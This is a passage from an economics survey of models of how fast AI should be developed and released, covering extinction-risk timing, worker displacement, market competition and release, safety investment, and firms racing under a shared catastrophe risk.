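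A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. About 2.5% of the people the model counts die during each year of waiting. If an immediate launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cut that risk by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting would raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%. That is a relative gain of 10%, which far outweighs the 2.5% of people who die. Later years achieve less, and once the risk is down to about 19%, the relative gain from another year only roughly offsets the deaths. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is therefore after 9.4 years, when the risk reaches that level.

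About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom treats these deaths as the main harm of delay. That is right only if the delay postpones a technology that would have saved them. Holding back one commercial model for six months might not postpone a cure for ageing at all.

Bostrom also argues that a pause is most valuable just before deployment, when researchers can study the finished system and use it to speed up their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan would not satisfy people who fear an accident during internal deployment. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move development to military programmes or less careful countries, and says that his calculations alone do not support any particular policy.

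Among people alive today, those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose than those who are young and comfortable, so they should prefer an earlier launch. Giving priority to the worst off therefore usually favours launching sooner.

On the online forum LessWrong, readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue after them. Bostrom replied that concern for parents has the opposite effect from concern for children, and that counting only existing people is one part of a sound moral view but not the view he would endorse overall. Readers also objected that the calculation leaves out outcomes worse than death that AI could produce, such as permanent servitude. Bostrom agreed with a suggestion that progress in longevity medicine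 without superintelligence would make a longer wait worthwhile.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can be too fast even when it puts nobody in danger. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) studies workers in occupations that firms automate. These workers cannot switch occupations immediately because they may have to wait for an opening or retrain, and some of their skills are useless in the new job. They expect to earn more later but can borrow little against those future wages.

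Suppose a displaced worker has $30,000 to live on this year and expects $45,000 next year. If doubling this worker's income always adds the same utility, an extra dollar now is worth as much as $1.50 next year. Now suppose faster automation would lower the worker's income by $1,000 this year and raise it by $1,200 next year. A firm that discounts at 5% would consider that a good trade, but it would leave the worker worse off. Firms invest according to market interest rates and ignore that automation reduces workers' incomes when they need money most. Beraja and Zorzi show that a tax on automation, combined with programmes that help workers change jobs, can make displaced workers better off without hurting the others.

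Beraja and Zorzi calibrate a richer version of the model to American wages since 1980. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its long-run level without a tax, and 22 years at the best pace. The tax needed for this starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. An earlier version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the overall gain at 4%, so the size of the effect of slowing automation is much less certain than its direction.

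*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) reaches a similar recommendation for a different reason. The government in its model wants to soften the losses of people who happened to be in the wrong job when a technology arrived. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of American workers in disrupted routine jobs leave them each year, so about three-quarters are still there after a decade. These workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. The best response would have been to tax automation at 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995 and then gradually lower the tax. This would have eliminated the workers' losses.

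Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slowing technological progress itself. A small tax on automation stops only uses that barely save firms money, so society loses little output. Slower progress makes every use more expensive, including those with large savings. With the right tax, faster progress is always beneficial. The two models therefore support slowing the adoption of job-replacing technology but not its development. They also give only weak support for delaying the release of a general-purpose AI model, since a delay withholds it from workers it would help as well as from firms that would use it to replace people.

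Both calibrations describe the automation of routine work over several decades. If AI automated as much work in five years, displaced workers' incomes would probably fall further before they found new jobs, and the best temporary tax would be higher. But both models assume that displaced workers can move to unaffected occupations. If AI replaced people in most occupations at once, a delay would postpone their losses, but they would still have few other occupations to move to.

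### Skills that nobody pays to keep

Workers who keep their jobs may still lose some of their ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026), workers maintain this ability by exploring, testing and correcting mistakes, which they do less when AI supplies the answer. The loss also harms other people, because skilled workers train colleagues and share ideas that others use. Users who ignore this externality rely on AI too much.

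In Battu's example, ability settles at about 95% of its maximum without AI and 71% when people use AI at half the maximum intensity. Above 58% intensity, ability eventually falls to zero. Giving up AI afterwards restores it only if some is left, though about 5% is enough in this example. Battu chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, not to match data. The effect reverses if AI encourages people to explore, for example by offering competing hypotheses for them to test. The remedy may therefore be a different product or way of working, rather than a later release.

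### Paying people instead of waiting

A common reply is that governments should let automation proceed and compensate those who lose from it. An editorial in the Miami Herald, *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026), accepts that AI may eliminate many jobs but opposes taxes meant to slow automation, arguing that the disruption also produces AI's enormous productivity gains. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models a version of this approach in which a majority of workers votes on taxes and a basic income. In the long run, this majority taxes capital more than labour, whatever the state of technology, and uses the difference to fund payments to itself.

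Economists who favour gradual automation largely agree that, in principle, aid to workers could replace a tax on automation. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, transfers that fully solved the borrowing problem would remove the reason for the tax. Lehr and Restrepo would also prefer aid aimed at displaced workers, but doubt that governments can cheaply identify who lost a job to technology. General income support does not fully replace the tax, because it also reaches people whom technology did not harm.

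Cost is the other obstacle. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to help as much as the best tax. For 10 million workers, that would be $200 billion, far more than the United States spends on its existing programme for workers displaced by trade. By the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's estimate, American users gain about that much from generative AI in 13 months. Those users could in theory compensate the displaced workers, but most of their gain is convenience rather than income that a government can tax.

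### What moves the best pace most

In the labour models, the timetable shifts by years but total welfare changes by a fraction of a percent. The differences can be much larger in the extinction models, where the answer can change from launching immediately to never launching. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how strongly the answer depends on the speed of safety research.

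| Yearly reduction in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

*Best delay in Bostrom's model if an immediate launch would have a 50% chance of killing everyone.*

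When safety research is fast, a delay of a few years is best almost regardless of value judgements. When it is slow, the best delay depends on the discount rate and the quality of life after launch. Productive research also keeps customers' losses from delay small. In a scenario by Gan, a company that does enough safety research before continuing development cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and its customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. However, that loss falls entirely in the first two years, and the scenario relies on judgements about the risk rather than measurements.

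The choice of whose welfare to count can matter even more. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, but the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Someone who cares about humanity's whole future is roughly in this position, because they would see a delay of some decades as a small loss. It would then be best to wait about 38 years, until the risk was around 1%, instead of 9.4 years, when it would still be 19%.

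A company leader's fear of dying gives everyone else only limited protection. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a catastrophe risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. So even without competitors, a chief executive who would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else could launch earlier than people who value future generations would want.

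## Models of product release in competitive markets

Companies whose products pose no risk of catastrophe also have to choose between selling a product now and improving it first. Industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, gives several reasons why an early, wide release can be worth more to the company than to society. It also gives reasons why companies may release too late. In one well-known model of unfinished software, a monopolist releases later than it should. Which of these reasons apply to AI depends largely on how its customers behave, which economists have begun to measure.

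### Taking customers from rivals

Suppose a company has improved its chatbot. Releasing the new version a month early would make users $10 million better off and shift $40 million in profit from a rival to the company. Hurrying would cost the company $25 million in overtime and extra computing. The company would gain $15 million, but society would lose $15 million because the $40 million only changes hands, so the release would be premature even though the chatbot harms nobody.

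This can happen in AI only if new models draw customers from rivals, not just from their maker's older models or from people who would otherwise use no AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) looks for this shift on OpenRouter by tracking the most popular models for about 20 days before and after major releases. Claude 4 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just as that model had replaced its own predecessor. Google's fast, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash had little visible effect on other popular models.

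Over 2025 as a whole, however, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point. The two findings are compatible because the market was growing quickly. If a company serves 50 of 100 users and a newcomer signs up the next 100, the first company's share halves even though none of its users left. Some of the newcomer's users might have chosen the first company if the newcomer had waited. Losing them would also count as business stealing, but it would not show up in a comparison over 20 days.

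### Customers who find it hard to leave

A switching cost is the money, time or convenience a customer loses by changing suppliers. If leaving a chatbot would cost a user the equivalent of $60, its maker can charge up to $60 more than an equally good rival over the time the user stays. Companies will therefore give up as much as $60 to win that user, through low introductory prices or an earlier release. If a million people a month are choosing their first chatbot, a company that delays its release by three months could lose 3 million users and $180 million in later profit. The users lose little from the delay if a rival's chatbot is almost as good.

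This motive requires many people who have not yet chosen a product and who tend to stay with the one they choose. Consumers seem fairly willing to move between products. In the survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users of AI chatbots used an average of 2.8 of them. About 31% of Claude users had switched to it from another product, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users, who had often started with ChatGPT. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so typical users may move between products less.

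Businesses seem more likely to stick with one model. Among customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that about half used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so these figures are weak evidence of loyalty to one developer over another. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* calls it surprising that older models keep users on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy. Customers may stay because testing alternatives is expensive or their software is built around one model, but they may also simply prefer it. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic totalling 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), favours explanations based on the difficulty of switching. It suggests that the first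 model to solve a real problem wins lasting customers, who build habits and workflows around it.

AI companies store a processed copy of a long conversation and charge much less to reread it, which makes it more expensive to switch providers partway through. In tests between two inexpensive models, *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending a 100,000-token history to a new provider cost about 25 times as much as continuing with the old one. Sending it to the old provider without a stored copy would have cost even more. The lock-in is weak because the customer pays this premium when the new provider first receives the history, and that provider then has its own copy.

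Competitors are also making it easier for users to switch, which reduces what a company gains by being first. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to transfer conversations from ChatGPT and Claude, and Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes a similar tool from Anthropic. Even fast-growing businesses may switch if it saves them enough money. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

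The evidence from prices is also mixed. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets AI companies' pricing as a sign that they put growth ahead of immediate profit, and notes that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell by about 90% in 16 months. Falling costs could explain much of that drop. If companies were using introductory prices to lock in customers, they should raise them later, but Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models, which only their developer or its partners can offer, kept their launch price throughout their lifetimes. New versions usually launched at similar prices to the old ones. Companies may still plan to raise prices once growth slows.

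### Fixed costs, short product lives and data

Developers spend a great deal training a frontier model before they can sell it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* points out that they need wide deployment just to break even. If training costs $1 billion and each subscriber brings in $5 a month above the cost of serving them, the company must sell 200 million months of subscriptions to recover the training cost. This gives it a reason to sell widely, but since the money is already spent whatever the release date, the training cost is a reason to sell early only if the company needs cash or the model will soon lose its value.

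AI models lose value quickly. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually held first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had been available ten months earlier. If a better rival will arrive in six months regardless, a three-month delay removes half the time in which a model can lead. A drug company with ten years of patent protection would lose only 2.5% of that time by waiting three months. A short product life therefore makes delay expensive for the company, while users lose only three months of the model's advantage over the next-best one.

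Early release can also give a developer more user data. If conversations with users improve the next model, and the better model attracts more users, a small lead could grow into a lasting one. This requires that rivals cannot get equally useful data elsewhere, and the record suggests that they can. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 led a composite of benchmarks until about April 2024, when competitors began to overtake them despite OpenAI's early start.

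### Selling first and fixing later

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a software company's choice between testing a product for longer and releasing it sooner and patching the bugs afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write whether a thousand or a million customers install it, whereas a carmaker that recalls a faulty model has to repair every car. A larger market therefore makes patching cheaper per customer and gives the company more reason to release early with more bugs. A company that invests more in patching can also release sooner.

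In the model, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be socially best. Suppose, for example, that having a program a month earlier is worth $3 to each customer, that the bugs cost each customer $1 until the patch arrives, and that patching costs $2 million more than fixing the bugs before release. Releasing early is then worthwhile only if there are more than a million customers. A monopolist whose high price limits sales to 800,000 should wait. At a lower price, 1.5 million people would use the program, and early release would be better.

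Arora and colleagues also consider two competing companies. The one whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts with more bugs, but customers can use it sooner and get better support later. Competition thus corrects some of the monopolist's delay, though it could in principle make the release too early.

Most people use leading AI models on computers that the seller controls. *Patching the Cloud* extends the patching model to software sold in this way, where the seller bears more of the cost of defects. In the extended model, the seller releases earlier, with more defects, and fixes a smaller proportion of them, so bearing more of the cost does not guarantee a later release. Even so, fewer defects may remain after patching than would be socially efficient.

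Users can also help find the defects. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) studies how producers' growing use of customers' error reports affects release and pricing. For AI, such reports are one way Gans's learning by doing could work in practice.

The case for patching a product after release applies to AI only when the developer can repair a fault soon enough and the people harmed are its customers. A chatbot that gives wrong answers about tax forms meets both conditions, because its developer can correct it for everyone at once and customers will pay less for it until then. If criminals use a model to steal a hospital's records, a later patch does not recover them, and the patients had no influence on the model's price. Developers also cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

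### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also make companies spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to at least two competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The language model lowers the agencies' costs but occasionally causes accidents, for example by giving a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancellation. The agency, rather than the provider, directly bears the resulting penalties or damage to its reputation.

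The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. The firms add safety training of their own and finally decide how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the accident costs that training can reduce. The firm collects k examples for safety training and the provider collects n, counting the model's original safety as one example. The provider's examples fit each firm's work less well, so ρ is below 1. β measures how fast accidents fall as data grows. If ρ and β are both 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider help a firm as much as 100 of its own, and four times as much effective data halves the accident costs.

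Each firm adds examples until its effective data, k + n^ρ, reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of an example and A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its unit cost. If the provider has already supplied that much, the firm adds nothing.

In this model, a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes some of those sales from other firms. Because part of its gain is their loss, safety is worth less to the industry as a whole than to each firm separately. This business stealing makes products safer by generally leading competing firms to invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit.

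Whether the firms invest too much for society can depend on how many compete. Tsoy defines market welfare as industry profit plus consumers' gains from what they buy. If β is 0.5 and the firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that five competing firms would each aim for 2.4 times as much safety data as maximises industry profit, and 12% more than maximises market welfare. Two firms would aim for 8% less than the welfare-maximising amount.

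However, more competition does not necessarily make products safer. Going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 26%, because each sells less and so gains less from reducing its costs. The firms' targets end up above the best level only because that level falls even further.

The provider has an incentive to invest because firms will pay more for a safer language model, but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose it receives half of each firm's gain through a flat subscription and charges running costs separately, while the firms still add their own data. If ρ is 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the optimal amount of safety data. If it charges per token instead, it collects about an eighth of the optimal amount in the five-firm example. A per-token fee raises the cost of every sale and loses the firm business to its rivals, so each dollar the provider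 receives costs the firm about $1.41 in profit.

In these examples, the shortfall makes safety more expensive, because every firm has to collect data that the provider could have supplied to all of them. The final products are no less safe, since the firms make up the difference, but they can become less safe when the provider does so much of the training that the firms add none. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more upstream safety, but each bargains alone and isn't compensated for the benefit its payment brings to the others.

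In Tsoy's model, competition between providers lowers their fees but doesn't change their investment in safety, as long as switching is costly enough for them to earn a profit. If firms use a model that anyone can download, safety is generally lower because no provider keeps investing on behalf of all the firms. A legal minimum never reduces safety, but a strict one can make firms give up the language model or drive the provider out of the market.

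The model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only everyday errors that become rarer with more training data. It also has no release date, so it bears on speed only to the extent that safety work takes time. Its measure of market welfare omits direct harm to consumers from accidents. Tsoy adds that harm in an extension and finds that including it can lower the optimal level of safety, because safer models are cheaper to use and firms sell more of a product that still causes some accidents. Most importantly for release decisions, a firm in the model will not pay to prevent harm to outsiders unless that harm also costs the firm something.

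### Why companies may be too slow

A company with market power may keep useful AI from people who would pay more than it costs to serve them. Suppose it can sell to 10 million people at $20 a month or to 20 million at $8, and serving each person costs $3 a month. The company would make a monthly profit of $170 million at the higher price and $100 million at the lower one, so it charges $20 and half the potential users go without.

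Market power also weakens a developer's motive to improve its models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet had nearly identical prices, so a customer who moved from one to the other brought Anthropic little new revenue. If Anthropic had been sure of keeping its customers, it would have had little reason to hurry, even though those customers gained a better model. The risk of losing customers to rivals provides that reason. Few companies exert this pressure with closed models. The number selling them on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while 75 developers had offered open models by the end of that period.

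Even in competitive markets, innovators collect too little of what users gain. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated the innovators' share at about 2.2%, slightly below the rounded 3% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. At 2.2%, a tool worth $1 billion a month to society earns its inventor $22 million a month. The inventor would not spend $50 million to finish it a month sooner, although society would gain $950 million after that expense. Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy and decades of innovation, so AI companies may keep more or less. Imitation is one reason the share is so small. In AI, Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, which passed most of the gain from that level of ability to users. Rapid imitation also concentrates a model's profit in its first months,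 so a company that waits while its rivals release can lose much of the small share it would have collected.

Concern for reputation also discourages early release. A company that releases a faulty product can lose existing customers as well as the new ones it hoped to win. If a business earns $5 billion a year in profit and a rushed release has a 10% chance of driving away a fifth of its customers for a year, the expected loss is $100 million. This risk deters a company only if customers would notice the fault, blame the right company and be able to leave. Easy switching discourages early release by making the threat of leaving more credible and by reducing the reward for capturing customers early.

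Customers seem to care about more than price. Closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025 despite costing several times as much as open ones. Demirer and colleagues suggest that brand reputation, privacy and customer support may explain the preference, though closed models may also be better in ways that benchmarks miss. *State of AI* likewise predicts that sellers of closed models will justify their higher prices through consistency and support for businesses. Customers can also react to a company's conduct. Engadget mentions OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as a possible reason to switch to Claude. But customers boycott a company over what they dislike, which may have little to do with how much its model harms other people.

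### When the private pace is too fast or too slow

These forces can be combined in a simple comparison. Let V be the total benefit of releasing a model a month earlier, and H the extra harm to expect. Society should release it early if V is greater than H. The company collects only a share s of the benefit and bears a share h of the harm, but it also takes profit R from rivals, including later profit from customers who then find it hard to leave. It releases early if

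sV + R > hH

In the table, an earlier release has a total benefit of $100 million, and the company collects 10% of the benefit and bears 20% of the harm. Under these assumptions, society should accept up to $100 million of expected harm.

| Profit taken from rivals | Most harm at which the company releases early | Company's pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Too slow if harm is $50–100 million |
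| $10 million | $100 million | Right |
| $30 million | $200 million | Too fast if harm is $100–200 million |

*How business stealing changes a release decision in an illustrative case.*

The company's choice always matches society's when R = (h − s)V. Without business stealing, a company releases too slowly if its share of the harm exceeds its share of the benefit. A moderate amount of business stealing can correct this, but a large amount makes the company release too quickly. If the company's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit, it already releases too quickly, and any business stealing makes the problem worse.

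Nobody has measured R for a major AI release. The OpenRouter data suggest that few customers leave a rival within weeks, but the data cannot show how many new customers would have gone elsewhere. They also predate the strongest models of 2026.

The share of harm that a company bears also depends on the kind of harm. In the last row of the table, the company gains $30 million from rivals. If the model's main fault is errors that annoy paying customers, the company might bear 80% of the harm and would hold the model back whenever expected harm exceeded $50 million, which is too cautious. If the main danger is that criminals will use the model against people who are not customers, the company might bear only 5% and would release early even if expected harm were $700 million, seven times the benefit.

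## Models of companies racing under a shared risk

A faulty product usually hurts the company that sold it and helps its rivals, but a catastrophe in which people lost control of AI could destroy every developer's business, whichever company caused it. Each company would then want its rivals to be careful, yet would still gain by getting ahead of them. Economists have modelled this conflict as a race, and they disagree about whether companies that fear a shared disaster can slow down without a government forcing them to.

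### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes no disaster equals its level of safety. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

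If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, in equilibrium, meaning that no team could gain by changing only its own choice. If µ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero. If two teams at full enmity each learn their own capability, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up.

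Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

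Suppose that winning safely is worth $100 billion to a firm, a catastrophe would cost it $400 billion, and whoever wins has a 25% chance of causing one. Winning is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400, or −$25 billion, while letting a rival win is worth −$100 billion. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it wants to be first.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in this model, but it lowers risk if the number of firms is below the critical size and raises risk if it is above. When there are few firms, they can spend the extra resources on safety as well as speed, so restricting their access to chips may backfire. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

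### What a month's delay has to achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world for a company to accept the delay. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do machine learning engineering by itself and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their chips to use for capability research. Each uses another 5% for safety research and the remainder to serve customers. If any of them loses control of its AI, all three lose everything.

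Slower capability research gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Let V be the amount by which a month's delay at every company would cut the total hazard over the takeoff period. If V is 1%, the delay raises the chance of survival by about 1% of its previous value, for example from 50% to 50.5%.

Suppose first that one rule binds all the companies. A month's delay costs them r, the monthly discount rate, because they receive their profits a month later. It doesn't change who is likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, because it delays every company equally. The industry as a whole therefore accepts the delay if V > r.

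A company that delays alone does less good and pays more. It causes only one Nth of the hazard, where N is the number of companies, so its delay cuts total hazard by V/N. It still loses r, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much arriving early matters. If π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, a month's delay costs one of N equal companies a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value. It accepts the delay only if

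V/N > r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying both sides by N,

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. The prize is half of the industry's value, and κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning by about 2.5. Under a common rule, the companies accept a one-month delay if it cuts hazard by more than 0.25%. If they chose separately but speed did not affect who won the prize (κ = 0), the threshold would be 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. In a race, it is 0.75% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%.

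For instance, if another month of waiting would cut total hazard by 3%, all three companies would gain by waiting together. A company that waited alone would cut the hazard by only 1% and lose about 2.75% of its expected value, so it would not wait.

### How fast the companies go

Each company slows down until the value of a further month falls to its hurdle.

| Case | Hurdle (a month) | Chips used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
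|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

*Gan's results for three companies. The figure of 37 months follows from the model's formula for arrival dates.*

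If speed no longer affected who wins the prize, the gap between racing and the common rule would shrink by 63 of its 69 percentage points, or 91%. If the companies already counted all the hazard they add, the same change would close only 39% of the gap. The contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

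Using 0.06% of chips for research is almost a pause. The takeoff period still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that each company's stock of chips doubles every six months whatever the company does, so the stock grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time. A company that had stopped improving its models might not keep buying chips at that rate.

The 75% risk and the 50% research share in the first row are inputs to the model. The risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the research share and then chose κ so that racing companies would settle on it. The model therefore can't prove that companies are racing, but it indicates how much a head start must be worth to them if they are.

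The results are sensitive to the size of that reward. If κ is half as big, the companies use 8% of their chips for research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it is twice as big, they use 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. The size of κ is very uncertain, because it is smaller if customers readily switch to a better AI that arrives later, and the evidence on switching costs is mixed. Leadership in superhuman AI might also last longer than leadership in chatbots.

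Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing companies then require each month of delay to cut the hazard by 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's requirement. The common rule uses 0.72% of chips for research and lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 44% on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces a 50% research share, because impatience and ignoring the hazard to others are enough to push companies past 50%.

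The results also depend on safety research reducing risk over time. In the model, a year of research cuts the danger of every later system by almost two-thirds. If research had no effect, even companies bound by a common rule would go as fast as they could.

Gan leaves out what companies earn from customers during the takeoff period, so the model covers development speed but not release dates. Like any coordinated pace, the common rule also leaves out the interests of users, who would wait 51 months longer for the best systems, and of bystanders, who would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, when safety research worked about as quickly as in Gan's, the best wait was roughly two to four years. By that comparison the common rule looks slightly too slow, though Bostrom started from a 50% risk and ignored future generations.

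### What would slow the race

If one company cuts its research to the coordinated share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because each now has a better chance of winning without hurrying. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if the same limit bound all three companies, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of that reduction.

UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which a firm that credibly commits to moving cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of N equal companies slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two companies any prize is large enough, but with four it must be worth more than eight times what each company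 is worth without it.

Requiring companies to do more safety research lowers the risk, but they respond by racing harder. If each must use 25% of its chips for safety research instead of 5%, it puts the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. The same share for safety under a common rule would lower the risk to 4.1%. The racing companies leave no chips for customers because the model doesn't count customer revenue. Real companies could not afford that, so Gan probably overstates how far they would offset the requirement. By the same reasoning, Gan expects the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to lower risk without slowing the race.

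Open source could in theory slow the companies as much as a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move all of them forward together, so the company would weigh the hazard and the time saved in the same proportions as the whole industry does, and the hurdle would fall to r. Releasing an AI model months after finishing it is very different, because the company keeps its head start in the meantime. Private research and foreign rivals who read the findings would weaken the effect further. The economic model also includes only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out criminals who could use what the companies published.

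Having fewer competitors lowers the risk in most of these models. If adding a company doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share, Gan's estimate is 53% for two companies, 75% for three and 81% for four. If each new company instead brings its own hazard, the companies may each do less research, but total risk still rises with every company added, up to the five that Gan tests. Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

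The case for fewer companies applies to shared catastrophes. Tsoy found that, for ordinary errors, rivalry can make firms spend more on safety than they would if they acted jointly. Mergers would also increase market power.

### Companies that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms set their speeds between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change them at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond the level that safety knowledge can handle.

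In the simplest version, the hazard above the safe level is a constant λ. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If two equal firms both race, their profits grow at α − β, and each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

where r is now the yearly discount rate. If they both pace themselves by advancing at speed g, profits grow more slowly but there is no hazard, so each dollar is worth

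1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing therefore pays both firms more if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that they give up by pacing.

Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, so g is 0.5, and α − β is 0.2. Profits grow by 20% a year under racing and 10% under pacing, so the firms prefer pacing if the hazard is above 10% a year. At a discount rate of 25% and a hazard of 15%, pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profit and racing is worth 5 times. At a hazard of 5%, racing is worth 10 times current yearly profit, so the firms race despite a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. An agreement between them would not slow them down, since racing is better for both. The reason to slow down would be the harm to everyone else, which neither firm counts.

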